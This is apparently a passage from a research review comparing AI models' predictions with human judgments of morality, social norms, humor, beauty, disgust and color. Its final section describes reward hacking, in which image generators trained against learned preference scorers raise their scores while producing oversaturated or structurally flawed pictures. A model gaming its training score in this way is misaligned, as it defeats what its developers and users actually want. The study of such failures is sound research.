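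A single phrase is less likely to mislead later models, but wording still affects their judgments. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault, then reworded the posts and asked again.

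Small edits, such as changing the weather or leaving out a sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. This is about what chance would produce, since 4 to 13% of verdicts changed when the models were given the same text again. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the reworded posts and found that all of them kept the original central conflict. But people might judge a narrator differently in the third person too, so some of the changed verdicts may not be mistakes.

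The instructions also affected the verdicts. On a smaller sample, van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, and whether the instructions came in the same message as the story. The verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary posts, because the sample had equal numbers of each kind of verdict, including the least stable one, "no one is at fault". A model's score on moral dilemmas therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

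### Stories that divide people

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) were unusual in estimating an agreement limit for moral judgments. Their dataset, *Scruples*, has about 32,000 stories from the same forum, with votes on whether the author, the other person, everybody or nobody was in the wrong, or whether readers needed more information. It also has 10,000 pairs of actions, each briefly described, and crowdworkers chose the less ethical action in each pair. In one pair, all five workers judged it less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

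To estimate the limit, Lourie and colleagues imagined a predictor that knows exactly what share of people would choose each answer, but not how the particular annotators voted. Suppose 60% of people think the first of two actions is worse. A majority of five annotators would choose that action only 68% of the time, so even this predictor would often be wrong. If 90% of people think so, a majority would choose it 99% of the time. The researchers used the annotators' votes to estimate how common each split is. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the possible answers.

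| Task | Best model in 2020 | People | Agreement limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was in the wrong in a story | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Which of two short actions is worse | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The best model, a version of RoBERTa, reached 93% of the limit on short actions but only 43% on stories. Lourie and colleagues suspected that it struggled with following the stories rather than with making basic moral judgments. Today's models follow long stories far better, so one might expect the gap to have closed.

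It hadn't by 2025. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 dilemmas from the forum, with an average of 32 verdicts each, and asked models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had. They then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from people with the share from each model. If 70% of people's verdicts and 95% of a model's were "acceptable", the difference was 0.25.

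That is the average difference for the best single models, which included GPT-4o mini and o1. Claude models averaged 0.28, and a panel of several models had the smallest difference, 0.22. The models matched people well when at least 90% of people agreed. When people split almost evenly, the difference rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the panel.

Disagreement among people can't explain those last figures, because the models only had to predict how people split. With 32 verdicts, a model with the right probabilities would typically be off by about 0.07 by chance on an evenly divided dilemma. As with contested hate speech, always answering "50%" would have been more accurate, with an error of at most 0.10 when the larger side had no more than 60% of the votes. Instead, the models tended to give the same verdict repeatedly, usually "acceptable".

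But part of the difference may come from the wording. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the posts so models wouldn't recognize the forum, but people had judged the originals. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest such rewriting can change quite a few verdicts.

Telling the models to answer as people of various ages and genders made the match slightly worse. Russo and colleagues found that ten values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values in the models' explanations, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2% of theirs. When they prompted the models with values that people had used in judging similar topics, the match improved by 64.3%.

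Votes on a forum are also a flawed measure of how people split, since commenters can read each other's verdicts. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026), 2,159 people judged dilemmas from the forum twice. Between the two judgments, some saw what share of the forum's users agreed with them. In this group, 15.9% of judgments changed or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in a control group that saw nothing about other people's views. Confidence rose in 25.9% of the judgments where it still could, compared with 8.6% in the control group. The split on a forum may therefore differ from the split among people who judge alone.

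### Differences between countries

People in different countries can agree on which of several acts is worst but disagree on how bad each one is. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 people to three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone sacrifices one person. Averaged over countries, 81% would divert the trolley to a track where it kills one worker, 72% would divert it if that worker's body is what stops it, and 51% would push a large man in front of it.

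All 42 countries had this order, but the rates of acceptance varied, and people in China and Japan accepted sacrifice much less often than people in the United States. In a population with the average rates, a model that gave everybody the same answer could match 81% of people on the first version but only 51% on the last. The participants were volunteers on a website, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so these rates may not hold for whole countries.

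Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave 52 models dilemmas about a self-driving car that can't avoid an accident. They measured how much each feature of the potential victims changed the probability that a model would spare them. Many models had the same preferences as people, but stronger. Being human rather than a pet and being in the larger group each raised the probability by more than 0.9 for GPT-4 and by about 0.6 for people. In these cases, GPT-4 therefore gave the popular answer almost every time, although a fair number of people would have chosen the other one.

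These results may depend on how the dilemmas were formatted. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2" throughout. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to such dilemmas changed when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead. Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up.

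Other researchers have compared models' moral judgments with people's answers to the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center surveys, which ask people in many countries about contested moral issues. According to *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), models rated most topics as more acceptable than people did and underestimated how much countries differ, especially over sexuality and the family. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models and those trained to follow instructions, such as GPT-4o, often matched the surveys better, but no model did well on every topic.

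#### Everyday norms in one society and in ninety

The clearest evidence comes from everyday norms, which concern how appropriate a behavior is rather than whether it is morally wrong. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 combinations of a behavior and a situation, such as laughing at a job interview. About 40 Americans had rated each one from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's predictions explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings, and GPT-5's explained 91%. Even a perfect model would explain only about 97% because the averages contain sampling error, an estimate based on the published sampling errors and an assumed standard deviation of 2 points across the averages.

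GPT-4.5 came closer to the average ratings than any of the 555 participants did, but as with jokes and photographs, beating individuals is a low standard. It also made some odd mistakes, predicting 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72, and 2.73 for reading in church, which people rated 6.43.

Some of the same researchers then ran a similar test in 90 societies, using ratings of 150 combinations by more than 25,000 people (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*). For each combination, they correlated a model's estimates for the 90 societies with the survey averages. A model therefore can't raise its score by correctly rating some behaviors as worse than others everywhere.

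| Model | Average correlation across societies | Spread between societies, relative to the survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 47% |

Correcting for noise in the survey averages and in the models' answers raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40, so noise explains little of the shortfall. The models also made societies look much more alike than they are. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about how cultures differ over vulgar behavior.

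The survey participants were mostly students, but asking GPT-5 to predict students' ratings barely helped. Asking in the local language raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries' ratings, whether asked in English or Arabic.

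Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. For three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was second closest. But the ratings weren't especially close to Americans' actual ratings. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how well their actual ratings matched the models' answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th.

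### Predicting one person's moral choices

An individual's moral choices are hard to predict partly because people don't always repeat them. For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including their number of children, their past drinking and how long they had been waiting. The researchers analyzed the choices of 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, including six pairs of patients that appeared twice in every session.

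On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when nearly all the differences favored one patient. A model that always predicted each person's usual answer would therefore be right about 94% of the time on the most stable pair and 80% on the least stable.

Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's choices. These networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group whose choices were least stable than for the group whose choices were most stable. A version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together did worse than the personal models in every group. GPT-2 is a very old model, so this is only weak evidence that personal training is better.

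Noise accounted for only part of the inconsistency. Some people came to rely more on the one or two differences that mattered most to them. In the least stable group, people changed how much weight they gave to each difference, and models trained on one session usually became less accurate over later choices. These people may have been thinking the problem through or getting tired, and their choices don't show which. Anyone modeling a person's moral judgments has to decide whether to target the first answer, the latest one or something in between.

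Describing a person's values to a model seems to help it less than one might hope in predicting that person's moral choices. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) asked speakers of six languages to choose between two actions in dilemmas such as what to do with a lost wallet. They also filled in questionnaires about their moral and cultural values and described themselves in their own words. The study then tested how well three language models could predict each person's choice from the questionnaires, the self-description or some of the person's earlier choices.

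The moral questionnaire helped most, but even with it the predictions weren't significantly better than chance. The models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so today's best models may do much better. Kumar and Jurgens don't report how often people would repeat their own choices, so it's hard to know how accurate the predictions could have been.

### Learning from similar acts

Most of these experiments tested what a model had already learned. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024), Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths asked whether a model learns moral ratings more easily if it groups actions as people do. They collected people's moral ratings of short descriptions of actions, and had both people and several language models judge how similar the actions were.

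A simple learning program then chose actions one at a time and received each one's human rating as its reward. It used the similarity judgments to predict the ratings of actions it hadn't tried. If helping someone across the street is judged similar to pushing someone into the street, because the descriptions share many words, the program will predict one's rating badly from the other's.

Programs learned faster when their similarity judgments were closer to people's. They also chose fewer immoral actions while learning and made better predictions about new actions. The same pattern held for ten kinds of value, including honesty and fairness.

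The advantage may arise because similarity judgments already contain moral information. If people call theft and fraud similar partly because both are wrong, then a program given these judgments already has some of the answers. A stricter test would measure similarity in ways unrelated to morality, such as where the actions take place or what objects they involve, and check whether the advantage remains.

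## Comparing the concepts on one scale

Raw scores can't show which concept is hardest for models. A correlation of 0.80 with the average of sixty people may be mediocre, while 0.50 with a single person may be close to the best possible. The table below therefore gives each result as a fraction of its agreement limit where the data allow. The agreement column gives the correlation between two people's ratings, or a near equivalent such as the ICC for one annotator or Krippendorff's alpha. A dash means the published results don't include the figure.

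| Concept and material | Agreement between two people | Agreement limit | Best model result | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color: similarity of 14 shades | – | – | 0.89 (GPT-4, 2023) | – |
| Musical pitch: similarity of notes | – | 0.95–0.97 | 0.92 (GPT-4, 2023) | 95–97% |
| Funniness: HaHackathon texts | 0.12 | 0.86 | about 0.5 (winning team, 2021) | about 60% |
| Funniness: cartoon captions, easier pairs | 0.36 (experts) | – | 82% correct (fine-tuned GPT-4o, 2025) | – |
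| Beauty: photographs | 0.40 | 0.99 | 83% of explainable variance (CLIP, 2025) | about 91% |
| Beauty: one person's ratings of artworks | – | – | 0.57 (Qwen3-VL, 2026) | – |
| Disgust: AI-generated images | 0.45–0.62 | 0.99 | 0.96 (Gemini 3 Flash, 2026) | 97% |
| Disgust: IAPS pictures | 0.35–0.52 | 0.98 | 0.88 (GPT-4.1, 2025, without the pictures it blocked) | 89% |
| Offensiveness: HaHackathon texts | 0.52 | 0.98 | typical error of 0.41 out of 5 (winning team, 2021) | – |
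| Offensiveness and hate speech: five datasets | – | – | up to 0.85 (small GPT and Gemini models, 2024) | – |
| Morality: photographs (SMID) | 0.40–0.60 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Morality: ratings of simple acts | – | – | 0.99 (GPT-5.4, 2026) | – |
| Morality: who was wrong in a story | – | 0.71 (F1) | 0.31 (RoBERTa, 2020) | 43% |
| Everyday norms: United States | about 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.95 (GPT-5, 2025) | 97% |
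| Everyday norms: differences between 90 societies | – | – | 0.33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) | 40% at most |

Several figures were converted to correlations from other measures. For funniness, HaHackathon reports only the winner's typical error, 0.50, which is 0.25 when squared. The average ratings had an estimated variance of 0.34, so well-calibrated predictions with that error would explain 1 − 0.25/0.34 = 26% of the variance. The square root of 0.26 gives a correlation of about 0.51. The figures for beauty and for American norms are also square roots of shares of variance.

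The dashes have different causes. Marjieh and colleagues took the human similarity ratings for color from older literature and could measure agreement only for the pitch and consonant ratings they had collected themselves. Pitch therefore replaces color here as a perceptual concept with a known limit. The limit for caption pairs depends on how many people rated each caption, which varies widely. Converting HaHackathon's error for offensiveness into a correlation requires knowing how much the texts' average ratings differ. Measuring a limit for one person's ratings of artworks would require that person to rate the same artworks twice.

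The results also span six years, from RoBERTa's 43% on moral stories in 2020 to Gemini 3 Flash's 97% on disgust in 2026, so part of the gap between these two scores comes from better models.

### Agreement from color to morality

In the table, people agree least about how funny a text is (0.12). They agree about as much on the morality of photographs (0.40 to 0.60) as on how disgusting pictures are. Agreement is probably highest for color, since separate groups of English speakers name colors very similarly. Agreement therefore doesn't fall steadily from color through disgust, beauty and humor to morality.

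Comparing concepts across datasets is risky because the raters and scales differ too. But the same people rated the HaHackathon texts for funniness and offense, and they agreed far more on offense. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a study of comments on Icelandic blogs, annotators had an alpha of 0.92 for disgust, 0.83 for sympathy, 0.24 for fear and 0.07 for mansplaining. They were labeling comments, not reporting how a picture made them feel, so the 0.92 doesn't belong in the table. Alpha can also be very low for a label that rarely applies. Still, disgust and fear are both basic emotions, and they were near opposite ends of the range in the same project.

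Moral judgments cover much of the range. People agree well about photographs that range from cruelty to kindness, but readers split almost evenly on many of the forum dilemmas, so agreement on those can't be much better than chance.

### Agreement and model success

If a model has learned only the shared taste, low agreement lowers its score against any one person, but dividing the score by the limit removes this effect. *Visual Affect Analysis* allows a fairly clean test of whether models also capture less of the taste people do share. The same group of people rated the same 480 AI-generated images for many reactions, and seven models predicted the average ratings, most of them in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026. The table shows the result of the best model for each reaction.

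| Reaction | Correlation between halves of the raters | Best model's correlation | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.98 | 0.96 | 97% |
| Craving | 0.94 | 0.91 | 94% |
| Amusement | 0.94 | 0.80 | 83% |
| Excitement | 0.94 | 0.72 | 74% |
| Awe | 0.89 | 0.75 | 80% |
| Arousal | 0.69 | 0.56 | 67% |

Models tend to get closer to the limit on concepts that people agree about more. But the models' shares of the limit differ by 20 percentage points across craving, amusement and excitement, even though people agreed equally well about all three. Craving may be easy here because of the pictures. When GPT-4.1 had to name the strongest emotion for each image, it identified all 40 craving images with no false alarms, so they must look quite unlike the rest.

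Gemini 3 Flash had one of the best averages over all the scales, but its score of 0.65 for amusement was the lowest of the seven models. This shows that a model's general skill at predicting feelings is a poor guide to its skill at predicting amusement, but one result can't show that newer models are getting worse at humor.

In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, Mehmood and colleagues (2026) had the same models rate images for contrast, colorfulness and overall preference. Preference was not the hardest for every model, although it is the most obviously a matter of taste. The models' rank correlations with people ranged from 0.54 to 0.86 for preference and from 0.14 to 0.86 for contrast. For colorfulness, Claude and Qwen both reached 0.93. The Intern model scored 0.14 for contrast but 0.89 for colorfulness, so the order of difficulty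 differed between models.

These numbers are shaky, because the p-values fit a ranking of only seven items. With seven items, swapping two that are two places apart lowers a perfect correlation to 0.86:

> 1 − 6 × (2² + 2²) / (7 × 48) = 0.86

We therefore can't conclude anything from the small differences, and even a gap as large as Intern's could be partly due to chance. The study does give us reason to doubt that a concept is easy for models just because it is closely tied to the image's physical properties.

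Color gives the same reason for doubt. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared eleven image networks with a color model that was fitted to a survey of 2,496 people and allows a shade to be partly red and partly brown. The best network's arrangement of colors correlated with the human one at 0.67, and the best network of any other type reached 0.58. Removing what CIELAB distances could explain lowered these figures to 0.47 and 0.28. The best results came from networks trained to fill in missing parts of images, which may have forced them to keep track of exact colors. Without an agreement limit, nobody knows how much higher than 0.67 a network could get, but networks clearly haven't fully learned how people arrange colors.

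### The choice of items and questions

Humor is a good test of whether the concept matters more than the material, because researchers have measured agreement about it in many ways. *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (2017) covers tweets, and *D-HUMOR* (2025) covers dark-humor memes.

| Question | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is it meant to be humorous? | English texts (HaHackathon) | 0.74 |
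| Is it dark humor? | Memes | 0.70 |
| How intense is the dark humor? | Memes | 0.59 |
| Is it humorous? | Spanish tweets | 0.57 |
| How funny is it? | Spanish tweets | 0.16 |
| How funny is it? | English texts (HaHackathon) | 0.12 |

So a dataset's being about humor is a poor guide to how well its annotators agree. The question they are asked matters most, since the 0.74 and the 0.12 come from the same annotators labeling the same texts. Training matters too, since the meme annotators had guidelines and expert supervision. For the Spanish tweets, agreement on what is humorous rose from 0.37 in an earlier project to 0.57, which the researchers credit to a clearer annotation page. When they kept only the eleven people who had labeled more than a thousand tweets each, agreement on funniness rose from 0.16 to 0.26.

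Changing the texts, however, made little difference to agreement on funniness, which was low in both English and Spanish. The concept does seem to have some effect on agreement, at least when untrained people rate by their own taste.

How much people agree about beauty depends heavily on the items they judge. Isik and Vessel report that one person's ratings correlated with the rest of the group's at 0.85 on average for faces and 0.31 for artworks, although both tasks ask for much the same kind of judgment. That gap is wider than most of the gaps between concepts. The items also have a large effect on how well models do. In the experts' caption contest, the fine-tuned GPT-4o fell from 82% to 63% when the captions were closer in quality. At HaHackathon, the winning system's typical error for offensiveness was 0.26 on tweets and 0.76 on jokes from a joke collection. Meaney and colleagues had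 chosen many of those jokes because they made fun of a group, whereas a system could get most of the tweets nearly right by predicting almost no offense.

The same thing happens with color words. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), each model named 957 color chips a hundred times. The study reports that all the models kept *yellow* and *orange* to a narrow range of hues but used some other names much more loosely. A model could use a name consistently and still be wrong, for example by reserving *yellow* for a few lemon shades and calling every other yellow something else.

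### Different weights and opposite tastes

Two people can disagree in ways that are easy or hard for a model to learn. Suppose three people judge paintings by how colorful and how detailed they are:

> Ana: 2 × color + 1 × detail
>
> Ben: 1 × color + 3 × detail
>
> Carla: 2 × color − 1 × detail

Ana and Ben both like color and detail, but they weight them differently. Carla likes a painting less the more detailed it is. The average of the three is 1.67 × color + 1 × detail. If two paintings are equally colorful, this average ranks the more detailed one higher, which is right for Ana and Ben but wrong for Carla. A model trained on the crowd average would be somewhat inaccurate for Ben and would steer Carla toward paintings she dislikes.

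A person's taste may not depend on any small set of shared features. For example, they may like a painting because it reminds them of their grandmother's kitchen. Such a taste would be even harder to model, because finding a few weights wouldn't be enough.

*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) tested which description fits people best, using ten datasets of faces, art, photographs and jokes with about 20,000 raters. Higashi fitted nested models, where each more complicated model contains the simpler ones as special cases. A more complicated model always fits the original data at least as well, so Higashi compared how well the models predicted the ratings of people whose data were not used in the fitting.

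For faces, different weights on shared features were enough to explain how people's ratings differed. People care about each feature to different degrees, but they rarely want the opposite of what others want. For artworks, 28% of raters, like Carla, fell on the opposite side from the population. The crowd average predicted individual ratings least well for jokes, at 0.34. If that is a correlation, it is almost the same as the 0.35 that HaHackathon's agreement figures imply for a model that has learned only the shared taste.

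The 28% figure depends on who is rating. In a second group that judged the same artworks, only 3.1% were on the opposite side. Such a difference can arise without anyone having a strange kind of taste. If people's weights for a feature follow a bell curve around a positive average, 28% of them will be negative when the standard deviation is about 1.7 times the average, and 3.1% when it is about half the average. So Higashi's two groups may have cared about the same features and differed only in how varied their weights were, or in how strong the typical preference was.

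This is fairly good news for personal predictors. If people differ mostly in their weights, a model needs to estimate only a few numbers for each person, and negative weights are no harder to estimate than positive ones. Ryu and Yanaka's regressions are consistent with people differing mostly in their weights for photographs, where eleven attributes were nearly enough. The evidence is weaker for artworks, where the same eleven missed much of what people cared about, though a larger set of shared features might be enough.

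### Concepts that models can't put into words

Spangher and colleagues tested whether models can pass a concept on in words. They covered about 1,200 concepts, far more than anyone else. Performance leveled off too low for 65 of them, including "comic voice."

The researchers found published figures on human agreement for 37 of the 65 concepts that models failed on, and people agreed poorly on only 24% of those 37. Among the 679 concepts that models could pass on or were steadily improving on, people agreed poorly on 53%. If anything, people agreed more about the concepts that models failed on.

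This evidence is tentative. The agreement figures come from many separate studies that used different statistics, and 28 of the 65 concepts had no figure. A few concepts are hard for both people and models. For example, human annotators judging how original a premise is reached a kappa of only 0.19. The limits also apply only to the model families tested. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that human disagreement is the main thing holding models back.

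### What makes a concept hard

A low score can have at least four causes: noise, differing tastes, dependence on the audience and missing data. They have different remedies, so it helps to tell them apart.

Asking people to judge the same thing twice shows how noisy their judgments are. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* did this with unfamiliar faces. For how masculine or feminine a face looks, two people's ratings correlated at 0.79 and one person's two ratings at 0.87. The difference between these correlations puts personal taste at about 0.08 of the variance, and the gap between 0.87 and 1 puts noise at 0.13. For how dominant a face looks, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.62, which leaves 0.25 for personal taste and 0.38 for noise. People's inconsistency therefore does more than their differing views to make dominance ratings hard to predict. Collecting more ratings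 per face would largely solve this problem for the average rating, but one person's next rating would still not be fully predictable.

Moral judgments are noisy too. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people twice, about a week apart, about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Almost half of the ratings changed, and 14% moved from one side of the scale to the other. The share that switched sides was 8% for killing a patient to transplant the organs and 20% for the least stable dilemma.

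The two rounds of answers to each dilemma correlated at 0.66 on average. Each correlation compares people's answers to the same dilemma, so the judgment they share doesn't affect it, and 0.66 is the share of their differences that lasted a week. The same calculation for the women in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, who were also retested after a week, gives 0.71 for abstract paintings and 0.65 for faces. People's moral disagreements about these dilemmas were therefore about as lasting as other people's disagreements about paintings. That may surprise those who expect moral views to be firmer than tastes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that nobody criticizes a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but people do object when someone changes their mind about capital punishment overnight for no reason.

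A model can learn lasting differences between people, but apparently only person by person. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, who judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive texts were. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education to the input improved the model's predictions for new texts a little. Adding an ID number for each annotator instead improved them much more, and using both worked about as well as using the ID alone.

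For annotators who were not in the training data, neither the ID nor the traits helped. The researchers found that the traits had mostly helped with people whose combination of traits was unique, so the model had been using the traits as a kind of ID. They got this result for all five qualities, which suggests it isn't specific to offensiveness.

Dependence on the audience is different, because members of one audience share tastes that other audiences don't. Researchers can detect it by training a model on one audience's ratings and testing it on another's. The joke model trained on Reddit votes did little better than chance at predicting the hired raters' choices. More Reddit votes would improve its predictions for Reddit but not for other audiences. The remedy is to choose the audience first and then collect its ratings. Two audiences can differ a good deal even about the same pictures,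 as Higashi's two groups of art raters show.

Missing data is the easiest cause to fix but the hardest to prove. One sign of it is a large improvement after a modest amount of training, as GPT-4o showed with the captions. The weak results on norms in 90 societies may have the same cause, which researchers could check by training a model on the survey's ratings of some behaviors and testing it on the others.

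Some failures fit none of these causes. When Alabau-Bosque and colleagues asked people which color goes with a word, they agreed almost equally about *banana* (0.90) and *apple* (0.89). The image-and-caption models chose yellow for *banana*, as people did, but chose blue for *apple*, where people chose red. They gave the same shade of blue for *toad* and *axolotl*, apparently as a default answer. Noise and taste can't explain the error on *apple*, and it is hard to believe that the models had seen too few pictures of apples.

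## What happens when a system optimizes for a learned concept

In the studies so far, models mostly rated jokes, pictures and remarks that already existed. Developers also use predicted ratings to decide what a system produces. They may have a model write many jokes and keep the one with the highest predicted rating, or train an image generator until its pictures score well. A scorer that is accurate on ordinary items can fail when used this way, because the highest-scoring items are unusual and many score high partly because the scorer overrates them.

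### Choosing the best of 1,000 jokes

A publisher has 1,000 new jokes and a scorer whose predictions correlate at 0.8 with the crowd's true average, meaning the average over an unlimited number of people. Assume that predicted and true ratings together follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure both in standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve is about 3.24 on average, so that is the winner's predicted rating. Its true rating is lower:

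> expected true rating = correlation × predicted rating = 0.8 × 3.24 = 2.59

The difference of 0.65 is the scorer's error. A joke can get a high score because it is good or because the scorer happens to overrate it, and the top-scoring joke is usually both good and overrated. With a correlation of only 0.4, the top-scoring joke's true rating is about 1.30, and roughly one time in twelve it is worse than the average joke.

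| Number of candidates | Winner's predicted rating | True rating, correlation 0.8 | True rating, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.89 | 1.95 |

The correlation to use here is a model's share of its agreement limit, because dividing a correlation by the limit removes the noise in the crowd's ratings. The winning system at HaHackathon reached about 60% of the limit for funniness, so the text it scored highest among 1,000 similar ones would have a true rating of about 1.9.

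In this table, a longer search always finds a better joke, even with the weak scorer. If that were true in general, an imperfect scorer would be wasteful but never harmful.

### Why a harder search can make the result worse

The table assumes that predicted and true ratings are related in the same way for all items, but researchers measure the correlation on ordinary items. It can break down for extreme items in at least two ways.

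First, people may like something only up to a point. Let *s* be how colorful a photograph is, in standard deviations above the average, and suppose that the scorer simply gives every photograph the score *s*. People like color too, but they dislike garish pictures:

> true appeal = s − 0.15 × s²

On ordinary photographs, the scorer's ratings correlate almost perfectly with true appeal, at 0.98. The highest-scoring of 1,000 photographs has *s* = 3.24 and an appeal of about 1.67, which is almost the highest possible. As scores rise further, appeal falls. The highest-scoring of a million photographs has an appeal of 1.3. A photograph with *s* = 10 has an appeal of −5, and only about one ordinary photograph in 2,300 is that bad.

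Nobody would find a photograph with *s* = 10 by sampling ordinary ones, but training can lead a generator to make such a picture. In *reinforcement learning*, the generator makes some pictures, a scorer rates them, and the training program adjusts the generator to make more pictures like the high-scoring ones. After thousands of rounds, the generator can produce pictures that it would almost never have made before training.

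Second, the scorer may have a rare blind spot. In the joke example, suppose one candidate in 10,000 is gibberish that gets a score of 6 although its true rating is −2. This hardly changes the correlation of 0.8, and a test on a few hundred jokes would probably not include any. A search through 1,000 candidates has about a 10% chance of including such a joke, which would then get the highest score. A search through 100,000 is nearly certain to include at least one, so it almost always ends with gibberish.

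### Image generators trained on preference scores

Both problems show up in image generators. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the generator Janus-Pro to get high scores from various programs. *Reward hacking* means raising the training score while doing worse at what the score was supposed to measure. One of the scoring programs was HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images.

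Training on HPS produced vivid colors and striking backgrounds, but the pictures often looked oversaturated and unreal. In the smaller generator, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose for a while, but the measurements began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps. Generators trained to score well on an object detector instead made simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle, and their aesthetic scores fell.

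Every version also made pictures with structural flaws, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body that merged into a bear's head. Hong and colleagues suspected that the scorers couldn't detect these flaws, so they collected 202 pairs of images, one flawed and one not. HPS scored the unflawed image higher in 108 pairs (53%), close to chance. A popular aesthetic predictor built on CLIP's features did so in only 84 (42%).

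They then made a scorer for this blind spot, ArtifactReward, which prompts a vision-language model to judge whether an image contains unrealistic flaws. They had tuned the prompt's wording automatically on about 200 images. ArtifactReward judged 80% of the pairs correctly. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of pictures from the larger, 7-billion-parameter generator after different kinds of training.

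| Training | Match with the request | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these scorers | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HPS, object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Training on HPS alone made the pictures prettier but less realistic. Adding ArtifactReward more than reversed the loss of realism, but also removed most of the gain in aesthetic quality. Some of that gain was probably just the exaggerated color that HPS rewards, so how much quality was really lost is debatable.

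Training on HPS improved the smaller, 1-billion-parameter generator on all three measures and raised its realism from 0.36 to 0.45. Optimizing for an imperfect score can therefore help a weak generator, much as the best of 1,000 photographs was better than the average one. GPT-4o's ratings are also a proxy for people's. ArtifactReward was wrong about 39 of the 202 pairs, and longer training might produce flaws that it misses too.

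Hong and colleagues also mention methods that penalize a generator for moving far from its original behavior. The penalty keeps its pictures closer to the kind the scorer is known to work on, but limits how much they can improve.

#### When the crowd's taste is the wrong target

Even a scorer that perfectly predicts the crowd average can steer a generator badly, because individual users may want something else. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) took 300 everyday captions and had a model add requests for qualities that people usually dislike but artists have used deliberately, such as gloom, blur or clashing colors. They then gave several scorers two images, one made from the original caption and one from the altered caption, and checked which image each scorer rated as the better match for the altered caption.

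HPSv3, a newer scorer than the one Hong and colleagues used, picked the requested image only 38% of the time. CLIP and BLIP, two older networks that match pictures with text and have no training on preferences, picked it 91% and 97% of the time. The requests can't have been too hard to understand, so training on preferences is the likely reason for HPSv3's low accuracy. Another model supplied the correct answers, but it agreed well with human judges (kappa = 0.80).

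Generators trained on such scores had the same bias. For DanceFlux, a version of the generator Flux trained on an HPS score and on CLIP, the picture made for the altered caption showed the requested qualities no better than the one made for the plain caption in about 64% of cases. DanceFlux also did poorly on unhappy faces. Its BLIP scores for how clearly a face showed the requested emotion were 0.61 for happiness and 0.27 for anger, while an ordinary version of Flux scored about 0.5 for both.

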